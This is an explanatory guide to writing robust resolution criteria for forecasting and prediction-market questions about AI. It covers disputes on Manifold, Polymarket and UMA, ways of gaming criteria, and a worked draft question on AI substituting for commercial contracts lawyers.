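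The researcher changed two other rulings after reading the comments. He decided that AI hadn't beaten the best StarCraft 2 players, which left the score unchanged because the experts' forecast was 50%. He also decided that AI could explain its moves in any computer game, partly because ChatGPT had given a clear summary of a game he had asked it to imagine watching. That change raised the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21.

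### Clarifications after people have bet

In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI overtakes every living programmer in January 2027. The original criteria for the Manifold market *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* required AI to be able to do every economically valuable coding task that a person can do. A single unsolved problem in a legitimate benchmark would be enough to resolve the market NO.

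A trader commented that being superhuman at coding takes more than doing well at individual tasks. The market's creator agreed and said the AI would have to replace any human developer in all their technical work, including designing systems, monitoring them and deciding what to do first. Only work specific to AI research was exempt. The trader thought this was right but said the written criteria had implied something different. The creator promised to clarify the text, and the page now has a clarification dated 12 April 2025. The market's probability was 40% in a copy from 2 August 2025.

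The new reading makes a YES harder to reach, so it lowers the value of YES shares people have already bought. Suppose a trader paid 45 each for 100 YES shares because she expected AI to solve every benchmark, and the price falls to 30 after the clarification. She has lost 1,500 in play money to the people who hold NO, although nothing about AI has changed. On a forecasting site without trading, one person's loss doesn't go directly to another, but people who forecast early are still scored on criteria they hadn't seen.

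A trader can also exploit clarifications deliberately. He could buy NO and then ask whether the AI must also monitor live systems. If the creator says yes, the trader can sell at a profit the same day. The creator could profit even more by trading before answering. Refusing to clarify doesn't help much, because traders would then spend two years guessing what the creator will decide.

A clarification can also replace the original claim with a different one. One prediction in *Which AI 2027 predictions*, another Manifold market, was that AI would be able to do everything a computer science degree teaches. In August 2025 the market's creator said he would judge this by whether there was an established consensus that AI could fully replace a junior software engineer. But a degree includes proofs that most junior engineers never use, and much of their work is on old code that no degree covers.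 Someone who had bet on AI passing university courses now had a bet on whether people agreed that AI could replace junior engineers.

### Sources that are wrong or late

Polymarket has used an online map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank, to settle bets on the war in Ukraine. In November 2025 traders bet on whether Russia would capture the city of Myrnohrad by mid-month. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map showed a Russian advance on 15 November, the bet resolved, and the advance then disappeared. Ukranews' *ISW analyst changed the battle map which affected bets on Myrnohrad* reports that traders bet $1.3 million in total and that the largest possible profit was 33,000%, so some shares had cost about 0.3 cents.

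The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms an unauthorised edit and apologises for it. Responsible Statecraft points out that ISW didn't mention gambling. ISW also dates the edit to the night of 15–16 November in US Eastern time, at least half a day later than 404 Media does. The claim that somebody changed the map to win a bet is therefore a plausible inference from the timing and the payout, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

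The contract would have been vulnerable even if the edit was an honest mistake. The rules of a similar contract, Polymarket's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30?*, made ISW's map the primary source and allowed a second map if the first was unavailable. Once Russia had captured the whole city, any later loss of control didn't count. Under rules like these, a map that is wrong for a few hours can settle a contract permanently. ISW has since started noting on its map when edits are under way and when they are final, so a question writer can require the final version.

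The source for the contract on the 2025 US government shutdown was slow rather than false. According to a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, the contract paid out based on when the website of the Office of Personnel Management, a federal agency, showed that the shutdown had ended. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update the site until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. a16z crypto invests in crypto companies and argues for a new method of resolving contracts, so its account isn't neutral, but the problem it describes is simple. The rule could have used the date of the signature and kept the website as proof.

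Sources can also contradict each other. The same article describes more than $6 million of trading on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. A resolver who relies on "official information" and one who relies on "a consensus of credible reporting" would reach different answers. If a question lists both, its writer also has to specify which takes precedence.

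### The suit and the token vote

Polymarket doesn't settle disputed contracts itself. It relies on UMA, a crypto project whose token holders vote on the answer. The process works like this:

1. Somebody proposes an answer and puts up a bond, a sum of money that backs the proposal.
2. Other people have a limited time to dispute it with a bond of their own. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. After a dispute, somebody can propose an answer again. If that proposal also meets a dispute, the question goes to a vote of token holders.
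4. Holders vote for 48 to 96 hours, with one vote per token. Those who vote with the losing side forfeit part of their stake to those who vote with the winning side.
5. The contract pays out according to the vote. Trading continues in the meantime, so people can bet on how the vote will go.

Voters have to judge a proposal on what was known when somebody made it. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution* describes a contract on which people proposed YES on 18 July, a day before the event happened. Nobody could submit a new proposal until the vote on the old one finished, so traders who were certain to win had to wait until 22 July, with their shares stuck at 99.9 cents.

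The best-known dispute was about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He had dressed mostly in military clothing since the invasion. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts that he wore a smart jacket to the Pope's funeral. Most news organisations didn't call it a suit, and the voters who decided the outcome ruled that it wasn't one. In June 2025 he wore a similar outfit to a NATO summit, and the BBC, the *New York Post* and others did call it a suit. The voters were supposed to follow both their own precedent and the press, which now conflicted.

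The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* reports that people proposed YES twice and each proposal was disputed. The final vote went to NO. Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* says almost $58 million had been traded by the day of the final review, while The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* gives $242 million. Trading during the dispute may explain part of the difference. Both figures count every purchase and sale, so the sum that changed hands at the end was smaller.

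The main charge against UMA is that its voters can own shares in the contracts they decide. Nothing in the system stops someone with many UMA tokens from buying NO and then voting for it. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes a growing backlash from users against decisions by people they can't identify. The Defiant reports that all UMA tokens together were worth only $95 million, less than half the volume of the suit contract, and that the top ten voters held about 30% of the tokens in an average vote. Those ten would need only just over two sevenths of the remaining votes to reach a majority.

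UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion, and that holders want honest votes because the token would be worthless if the system were corrupt. That incentive works for somebody whose wealth is mainly in tokens, but it fails when a voter's bet is large compared with the damage to his tokens. For example, a holder with 1% of the tokens, worth $950,000, might also have a $200,000 bet on the contract. If a dishonest ruling saved his bet but lowered the token's value by 5%, he would lose $47,500 on his tokens and save $200,000.

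A voter with no bet may still vote against her own belief. Alexander describes the vote as a contest to pick the winning side. When the facts are clear, telling the truth is the obvious way to win, and an attacker who buys tokens to force a false answer loses money to everyone who votes honestly. That protection is much weaker when the facts are unclear. A voter who thinks the jacket was a suit protects her stake by voting NO if she expects most voters to say it wasn't.

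For the same reason, a lopsided vote isn't strong evidence that the answer is right. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 98.6% of the voting power in a 2026 vote supported NO on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. The company had disclosed selling 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. The contract's rules may have justified the ruling, but the near-unanimity doesn't show that they did.

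Having a company's staff resolve contracts instead of token holders removes that conflict of interest, but it doesn't prevent disagreement. During the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics without a microphone. *It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe, reports that Polymarket ruled that she had performed, whereas Kalshi, whose staff resolve its contracts, read its own rules more conservatively. More than $47 million had been traded on Kalshi's version and more than $10 million on Polymarket's.

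### Real money on AI

The AI contracts with the most money bet on them depend on narrow events. Drew reported for The Information, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in one week. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* is much closer to the question of whether AI can replace professionals, but only $78,000 had been traded on it by June 2026.

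Contracts on the best AI model usually rely on a leaderboard. One version of Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* uses the Chatbot Arena ranking, in which people compare two models' answers, with "style control" switched on. This setting adjusts for factors such as the length and formatting of the answers, and switching it off could produce a different winner. If two companies' models remain tied after the other tiebreakers, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins. Alphabetical order has nothing to do with which model is better, but using it helps avoid a dispute. A similar contract on whether Anthropic would lead at the end of June 2026 had a volume of $1.82 million.

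Release dates can be ambiguous because companies release models in stages. The rules of Polymarket's *Will Gemini 3.0 be released by November 30?*, which had a volume of $6 million, counted an open beta or an open waitlist as a release but not a closed beta, and required a public announcement by Google. A later contract, Polymarket's *New Gemini reasoning flagship released by...?*, also accepts a publicly accessible model that Google has labelled on its website without announcing it. It excludes labelling errors and placeholder text, probably because traders search company websites for any mention of a new version.

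Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) required Astra to be available to the general public. In a copy from August, traders gave this a 13% chance by the end of that month and a 40% chance by 15 September. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and said paying ChatGPT users would get access over the coming days. A trader betting on the date of the launch announcement and one betting on the date an ordinary customer could log in were making different forecasts, although both would have called it the release date.

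The AGI contract has the opposite problem: its rule is easy to apply but depends on what a company says. It resolves YES if OpenAI or an official representative announces that the company has created AGI by the end of 2026. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* shows a price of 14 cents on 18 May. In September, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) reported a claim by Nvidia's head that AGI was already here, but he doesn't speak for OpenAI. If an OpenAI executive made the same remark in an interview, traders would have to argue about whether it was an announcement, even though the company's technology would be the same either way.

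Employees of AI companies also have an advantage on contracts like these. Drew describes companies scrambling to stop staff from betting with confidential information. Alexander thinks insider trading makes prices more accurate, even if it is bad for the other traders. That view is reasonable when an employee only knows the release date, but an employee who can delay a release by a day, or post a sentence that counts as an announcement, can change the outcome.

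No dispute over these AI contracts seems to have been as large as the one about the suit. The closest may be the dispute over Polymarket's question on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, where traders who read only the headline lost to those who had read the rules.

### How often disputes go badly

Alexander's impression is that Polymarket and Kalshi handled their disputed contracts as well as possible. He considers the dispute over the suit a legitimate disagreement. A menswear writer told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people wouldn't think of it as one. Alexander names only one case where he thinks UMA's system really broke down, a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. In March 2025, YES holders waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, then pushed through their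 claim that an apparent agreement in February had counted. DL News reports that the $7 million contract resolved YES although the two countries had no official agreement.

He is probably right about the typical contract, since UMA has handled thousands of cases and only a handful became notorious. But he has long advocated prediction markets, and the Myrnohrad payout also looks like a failure, even if the source was at fault rather than the voters.

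The low rate of bad rulings is also less reassuring for questions about professional work. Alexander notes that sports make up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, and a final score needs little interpretation. If 1% of sports contracts and 20% of contracts on vaguer events, such as AI replacing accountants, led to a dispute, a site with 90% sports contracts would have an overall dispute rate of only 2.9%.

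### The same tricks against an accountant

Nobody appears to have gamed a question about AI replacing a professional yet, so the examples here are invented. They use Dana Whitlock's profession and the deployment condition proposed earlier, that 20 firms use a system for a year and it completes at least 85% of their small clients' accounts.

A source could fail in the same way as the map or the agency's website. Suppose the criteria rely on a professional body's web page that lists firms using AI for year-end accounts. An employee could add three firms the night before the deadline and remove them the next morning. Or twenty firms could qualify in December but not appear on the page until February. People could also dispute the wording, since "prepare accounts" is at least as open to interpretation as "suit". If token holders decided the dispute, some of them might be accountants with a stake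 in the outcome.

The people whose work the question measures can also change the event being forecast. A developer might want the headline that AI has replaced accountants far more than it wants to win a bet, so it could have reason to game the question even when the market is small.

The easiest way to game a criterion is with a **staged demonstration**. Suppose a system gets the builder's accounts right on 30% of attempts. If the developer runs it ten times in private, the chance of at least one good run is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The developer can then show journalists a genuine recording of that run, and a question that resolves on a credible demonstration would wrongly resolve YES. To prevent this, the criteria can require an outsider to choose the client's file on the day and count every attempt.

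A hand-picked client list is harder to detect. Suppose a firm has 60 clients with tidy records and 60 with messy ones. The system completes 95% of the tidy accounts and 55% of the messy ones, or 90 of 120 (75%). Before the year begins, the firm tells 40 of the clients with messy records to find another accountant. The system now completes 57 of the 60 tidy accounts and 11 of the 20 messy ones, or 68 of 80 (exactly 85%). The firm still gave the system all its clients' accounts, as the condition requires, and it may have dropped the 40 for ordinary business reasons. To account for this, the criteria could use each firm's client list from a year before it adopted the system and count as a failure every client the firm has since dropped.

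**Hidden human help** would break the condition, but the firms might not know about it. The developer could employ accountants to correct the system's work before the firm receives it. With 20 firms, 60 clients each, and an hour of correction per client at £40, this would cost £48,000, which is very little for an AI company. An auditor who looks only at the finished accounts would see excellent work and miss the corrections. The criteria could require access to the developer's records of who worked on each file. A firm could also submit a month's accounts at two in the morning and see whether they take longer than usual, which would suggest that people are involved.

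**Changed job titles** can distort the resolution of a question based on employment figures. If a firm with 100 accountants renames 30 of them "AI accounts reviewers", its number of accountants falls by 30%, even if they all do the same work as before. The firm may do this to impress investors, or because the new title makes recruitment easier. A title can just as easily stay the same while the work changes. Whitlock could remain an "accountant" for years after her only task is to click "approve" on accounts she no longer reads. A survey that asks workers what they did last week would catch both problems, provided they answer honestly.

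## What does a complete set of criteria look like?

Each of those tricks exploits a single condition, but a forecaster has to predict whether all of a question's conditions will hold at once. To show how the conditions fit together, this section gives a full draft for the question "Will an AI system be able to substitute for a commercial contracts lawyer with three to five years' experience by the end of 2029?" The draft is original to this reference, and no forecasting platform has used it.

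A commercial contracts lawyer drafts, reviews and negotiates agreements for the sale of goods, software and services. Suppose a small software company sends its standard contract to a large retailer, and the retailer's lawyers mark sixty changes in the text (called redlining) and return it. The software company's lawyer has to decide which changes to accept, rewrite the clauses, and tell the sales director what the company is risking. After three to five years, a lawyer usually handles a deal like this alone and takes unusual ones to a senior colleague.

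### Where to set the pass mark

Requiring AI to get 90% of contracts right would hold it to a higher standard than lawyers met in one benchmark. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes 30 drafting tasks that commercial lawyers and 13 AI tools attempted. The lawyers had ten years' experience on average, but only 56.7% of their drafts were reliable. The best lawyer reached 70% and the best tool 73.3%, a difference of one task.

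Lawyers did much better than AI tools in an earlier redlining test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. In February 2025 it reported that lawyers had passed 79.7% of 69 checks, while the better of two AI tools, from the legal AI company Harvey, scored 65.0% in the results table and 59.4% in the text. Only 59.4% corresponds to a whole number of checks (41), so the table is probably wrong, but traders could still have disputed how to resolve a question with a 60% threshold.

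Negotiation seems to be harder for AI than drafting. In June 2026 Crosby, a law firm built around AI, and the data company micro1 released RedlineBench, in which models negotiate software contracts over four turns and AI judges mark them against criteria written by lawyers. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 50.5%. All four models did worst on the opening turn, scoring 18–30%, when they had to find the important issues themselves. They passed 80–99% of the items that called for accepting the other side's change, but only 6–50% of those that called for refusing it. Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) adds that human lawyers were better at finding new ways to reach a deal, and that Crosby employs skilled lawyers for this part of the work. But micro1 gives no score for a lawyer marked against other lawyers' criteria, so the 50.5% doesn't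 show how far the models are behind lawyers.

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark has the same gap. A task passes only if the work meets every criterion. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), the leading model in November met 96.3% of the criteria but passed 27.1% of the tasks. A careful lawyer might also miss one criterion in thirty. The best score in Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, from May 2026, was 7.1%. Vals AI has since changed the test, so 7.1% and 27.1% aren't strictly comparable, but a fixed threshold set in spring could easily have been out of date by autumn.

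All this favours setting the pass mark relative to lawyers who do the same work. Serious errors need a separate limit, because an average hides them. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for work with a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. The model Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than the top-ranked Astra for Law 6.2 (96.0% against 94.4%), but it made 1.68 material hallucinations per task, against 0.03, and scored 8.9% instead of 20.8%. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) goes further and scores a contract clause by its worst defect.

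A limit of zero would be unfair, though, because people make serious errors too. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that 16 professors compared answers to students' contract law questions blind and preferred the AI's 75% of the time. ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* reports that they flagged 12% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning, against 3.5% of the AI's. Tutoring differs greatly from client work, so the study provides little evidence about substitution, but it is a reason not to assume that the human baseline is free of serious errors.

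Isolated questions about contracts can also be a poor test of legal skill. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) asked people to predict a hidden contract term. Lawyers were right nearly 60% of the time and lay people 55%, so an AI could match the lawyers on this task without being much better than a lay person. The draft therefore uses whole pieces of client work.

Practising lawyers, rather than an AI model, should do the marking. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o gave AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam far higher marks than the human examiners did. But it is difficult to keep human reviewers from knowing which answers are AI-generated. The graders in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) often suspected it from an answer's style. Length can also reveal the source. In RedlineBench, lawyers' edits averaged 101 characters while the models' edits averaged 318 to 518, a difference that no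 formatting rule can hide.

### Who may do the work

American states forbid the unauthorised practice of law, but their definitions of it differ and may change before 2029. The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing unauthorized practice of law regulations to embrace technology* offers model wording with two options. The first would reserve only representation in court for licensed lawyers, while the second would also reserve giving legal advice and preparing documents for other people. An AI company could sell finished contracts directly to clients under the first option but would need a lawyer under the second.

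The Utah Supreme Court seemed interested in exemptions for AI, according to minutes from one of its committees (2026). The non-profit Upsolve challenged New York's rules as a restriction on speech, and Pro Bono Institute's *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court chose a standard of review that makes such rules easier to defend. Some regulators may stop enforcing them, which is the approach in IAALS and the Duke Center on Law and Tech's *Non-Prosecution Policy Toolkit* (2026).

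The draft allows a lawyer's signature because the rules may change. It also counts companies that use AI on their own contracts, because the model wording restricts preparing documents for others.

### The draft

> **1. Intention.** The question is whether an AI system can do the work of the lawyer in clause 2 well enough for an employer to use it in that lawyer's place. The question can resolve Yes even if nobody loses a job. If another clause is unclear, the panel chooses the reading closest to this intention.

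A resolver can't settle a doubtful case sensibly without knowing which meaning of "substitute" the writer had in mind.

> **2. Reference professional.** The lawyer gained a licence in a US state three to five years before the test and has spent at least half of their working time over the past two years on commercial contracts. Each study recruits at least 20 such lawyers from at least ten employers and gives them the matters as ordinary paid work. They may use templates and legal databases, with generative AI features switched off.

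Vals AI's lawyers in 2025 didn't know they were part of a study either, so they had no reason to work more carefully than usual.

> **3. Tasks and weights.** Each study uses 200 matters, or pieces of client work: 70 reviews of the other side's draft, 60 negotiations of at least three rounds against an experienced lawyer, 40 first drafts from a client's instructions, and 30 pieces of written advice on whether to sign. In at least 50 matters, the file lacks something the lawyer needs, and the instructions don't mention it.

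The tasks come from O*NET's list for lawyers, which Virginia Career VIEW reproduces. That list also includes tasks outside this speciality, such as selecting jurors and drafting wills, so the weights (35%, 30%, 20% and 15%) are a judgment about the speciality.

> **4. Human help.** The system may have the templates, negotiating instructions and past contracts that a new colleague would get, plus up to 40 hours of technical set-up per study. It may ask the client questions, and a person may pass them on word for word. Nobody may correct its work, choose among its drafts or point out which issues matter.

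The models' low scores on RedlineBench's opening turn suggest that someone who pointed out the issues would be doing the hardest part of the job.

> **5. Cost and time.** In each study, the system's total cost, including set-up, must not exceed the reference lawyers' total pay for the same matters. Its median working time must not exceed theirs.

The leading model in Vals AI's November run cost $10.55 and took 29 minutes per task, so this clause will probably matter only if a developer spends extravagantly on computing to pass.

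> **6. Test.** For each matter, three lawyers with at least eight years' experience of commercial contracts review the system's work and a reference lawyer's, in the same format and without knowing which is which. Work is acceptable if at least two reviewers would send it out without a material change. Across all qualifying studies, the system's share of acceptable work must be no more than 5 percentage points below the reference lawyers', and no more than 20 points below in any of the four kinds of task. Its share of matters with a serious error must be no more than 3 points above the reference lawyers'. Serious errors are invented law, false statements about the documents, and terms that, against the client's instructions, expose the client to a loss of over 10% of the contract's value. Reviewers also guess which work was the system's, and the study reports how often they were right.

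A relative mark requires the system to be about as good as the lawyers. The limits on single tasks and serious errors prevent good routine work from making up for a disastrous failure.

> **7. Published evidence.** At least two qualifying studies must report on the same system. Their authors must register the method in advance and have no financial tie to the developer. The studies must share no authors or matters, and the developer must have no right to withdraw from them. Every qualifying study of the system counts, whatever its result. The studies don't need peer review.

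At least one major company took part in a 2025 comparison of AI and lawyers on legal research and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

> **8. Use.** At least ten US law firms or company legal departments with no financial tie to the developer must have paid for the system for six consecutive months. During that time, they must have given it either all or a random half of their new matters of the kinds in clause 3. An independent auditor compares 200 of these matters with 200 that lawyers with three to five years' experience handled at the same organisations in the previous year. The share of matters that a supervisor materially corrected or took over must be at most 5 percentage points higher for the system than for the lawyers. New versions of the same product count as the same system.

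Six months include two quarter-ends, when sales teams rush to close deals and nobody has time to pick the easy contracts for the AI.

> **9. Legal duties.** If a law, regulator, court or insurer requires a licensed lawyer to approve the work, the approval doesn't count as human help or as a correction unless the lawyer makes a material change.

Otherwise a state's licensing rule could force a NO however good the system was.

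> **10. Resolver.** A contracts lawyer, a statistician and an experienced question administrator, all named when the question opens, decide by majority. Each has a named substitute. None may bet on the question or have a financial interest in a legal AI company. They may decide what counts as material, comparable or serious, but they may not change a number, a task or a date. They publish a draft ruling with reasons and allow 30 days for objections.

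The panel needs freedom over words that no definition can exhaust, but forecasters can rely on the numbers only if they stay fixed.

> **11. Lost sources.** The panel saves each registered method, report and audit when it appears and may use its copy if the original disappears. A study stops counting if its authors retract it before the final ruling.

A website closing shouldn't change the answer, whereas a retraction is a reason to think the evidence was wrong.

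> **12. Dates.** The tests and the six months of use must end by 31 December 2029, when forecasting closes. Reports and audits count if they appear by 31 December 2030. If no system has two qualifying studies by then, the panel annuls the question. Otherwise it resolves YES if one system meets every clause, and NO if none does.

Reviewers need the extra year to mark the work, and annulment keeps a lack of funding from looking like a failure of AI.

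Clause 6 is fairly lenient. If the lawyers' work is acceptable 60% of the time, a system that is exactly as good has about a 93% chance of staying within the 5-point limit over 400 matters, and a system that is 10 points worse has about an 8% chance. The other limits lower both figures slightly. If many of these weaker systems took the test, though, one could easily pass by luck. The audit in clause 8 gives the panel a second chance to catch it.

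The test's two studies would cost about $600,000, not counting the AI or the opposing negotiators. This assumes $1,500 per matter, with the reference lawyer working four hours at $150 an hour and each of the three reviewers working one hour at $300. Marking by AI would be much cheaper, and Vals AI chose it in 2025 because marking everything by hand would have taken over 400 hours. Metaculus would also have to make an exception for the question, because it normally rejects questions that take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

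### Eight outcomes

Suppose a developer announces that its internal system beat lawyers on 500 contracts, but it never publishes the data or lets outsiders test the system. Two qualifying studies find a rival's product 12 points behind the lawyers. The panel rules NO. The developer's unpublished result is even weaker evidence than the favourable tests companies already publish of their own products, such as LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026), in which an AI judge compared the company's reviews with those of general-purpose models.

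If the funder had withdrawn and nobody had tested any system, the panel would have annulled the question, even if the developer had made the same announcement.

In another outcome, two studies test a product in March 2028, it passes, and both papers clear peer review in late 2029. By then the developer has retired the tested model and replaced it with newer ones, but twelve legal departments have kept using the product, and the audit is satisfactory. The panel rules YES because the product counts as one system despite the model changes. If the developer had withdrawn the product after four months, the panel would have ruled NO for lack of use, even though the system could do the work.

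Two studies may also disagree. Suppose each study compares 200 pieces of lawyers' work with 200 of the AI's. In the first, 116 of the lawyers' pieces and 122 of the AI's are acceptable, which puts the AI 3 points ahead. In the second, 132 of the lawyers' pieces and 110 of the AI's are acceptable, which puts it 11 points behind. Across both studies, the lawyers have 248 acceptable pieces out of 400 and the AI has 232, a gap of 4 points. If the system meets the other clauses, the panel rules YES. This may feel uncomfortable because the AI fell short in one of the studies, but a panel free to choose the better study could have justified either answer. If the AI had produced six fewer acceptable pieces in the second study, the gap would have been 5.5 points and the ruling NO.

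A system can also do well overall but fail at one part of the job. Suppose one beats the lawyers by 6 points on reviews, first drafts and advice but trails by 25 points in negotiations because it gives in too easily. Its overall gap is 0.30 × 25 − 0.70 × 6, or 3.3 points, which is within the limit. The panel still rules NO because the gap in negotiations exceeds 20 points, which means an employer would still need somebody to negotiate.

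Suppose a system passes both studies comfortably, but professional insurers refuse to cover its work and only three organisations use it. Under the text of the criteria, the panel has to rule NO, but this is a false NO for anyone who wanted to know what AI can do.

In a seventh outcome, a system meets every clause while the number of American lawyers rises by 4%, because companies negotiate more contracts now that each one costs less. The panel rules YES, because the criteria don't require anyone to lose a job.

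The draft gets the last outcome wrong. In it, a system passes both studies, and forty law firms adopt it. Their insurers require a lawyer to sign every page. The lawyers rarely change anything, so the audit is satisfactory, and the signatures don't count as help. But each lawyer spends three hours checking a contract that would have taken four hours without AI. The question would resolve YES under the draft, although the firms still need three quarters of the lawyer's time.

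### Fixing the signature clause

Outcomes like this are quite likely. In Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a company that sells legal AI describes its output as a first pass and says the legal expert makes the final decision. A State Bar of California staff report presents updated guidance on how lawyers' existing professional duties apply to AI, including AI agents. A conscientious lawyer may therefore read everything closely even if the system rarely makes mistakes.

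Clause 5 doesn't catch the problem because it covers costs only in the studies, where no lawyer approves the AI's work. The revised clause 9 adds the sentence in bold:

> **9. Legal duties (revised).** If a law, regulator, court or insurer requires a licensed lawyer to approve the work, the approval doesn't count as human help or as a correction unless the lawyer makes a material change. **At the organisations in clause 8, the median time that lawyers spend reading, checking and approving the system's work on a matter must be no more than a quarter of the median time that lawyers with three to five years' experience spent on comparable matters in the previous year.**

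The case of the forty firms now resolves NO. It would have resolved YES if their lawyers had needed only 45 minutes per contract. The three cases that resolved YES earlier (the retired model, the conflicting studies and the rise in employment) now also depend on how long lawyers spent checking the work, which those cases didn't specify. Changing one clause can easily affect cases that seemed settled, so it's worth running all of them again.

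The limit of a quarter is debatable. BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* describes a vendor's test in which an attorney took about ten hours to review 19 contracts, or 32 minutes each. A quarter of that is eight minutes, which is hardly enough to read a contract properly. At a firm that handles mostly short reviews, the revised clause could therefore produce a false NO. A higher limit would avoid this but would accept systems that save less of the lawyer's time.

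Before publishing, the writer can give the draft to a few forecasters and ask for their reasoning. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* recommends this check for its own AI forecasters. The criteria are too loose if the forecasters spend their effort arguing about what the question means instead of what will happen.

### Three questions instead of one

No revision of clause 8 can fix the outcome with the insurers while the question requires both ability and use. The writer can instead ask three questions that share definitions:

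> **Ability.** Will one AI system meet clauses 2 to 7 in tests that end by 31 December 2029?
>
> **Use.** Will at least 10% of 500 randomly surveyed US company legal departments report that an AI system handled most of their new commercial contracts in the second half of 2029, with lawyers spending no more than a quarter of the usual time on each?
>
> **Employment.** Will the surveyed departments employ at least 20% fewer commercial contracts lawyers with three to five years' experience at the end of 2029 than at the end of 2026?

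The third question uses the survey because lawyers are a single occupation in official employment figures, so a drop in the number of contracts lawyers would barely show.

Forecasters can also link the questions by estimating how likely each is to resolve YES if another does. Suppose a forecaster gives ability a 50% chance. She gives use a 30% chance if a system passes the tests and 10% if none does, since some departments will accept cheap work that is worse than a lawyer's. Her forecast for use is then 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.10, or 20%. She gives the fall in employment a 40% chance if use resolves YES and 10% otherwise, so her forecast for the fall is 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 16%. Half of that 16% comes from cases where employment falls even though few departments rely on AI, perhaps because of a recession. If a single question had required both ability and use, she would have entered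 15%, and nobody could have worked out her other estimates from that number.

Splitting is better when some parts could easily be met by the deadline and others not, and readers would respond to them differently. For example, a law school planning its courses may care mostly about ability, while a student choosing a speciality may care mostly about employment. Splitting also keeps a dispute over the survey from affecting the result of the tests.

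One combined question is better when a decision depends on several conditions all being met. A legal department might plan to stop hiring junior contracts lawyers only if a system passes the tests and the department's insurer accepts the work. With separate forecasts, the department would have to guess how the two are related. Two people making a bet will usually prefer a single answer that settles who pays. If only eight people are likely to forecast, three questions may get three or four careful forecasts each, which is too few to justify the extra detail.
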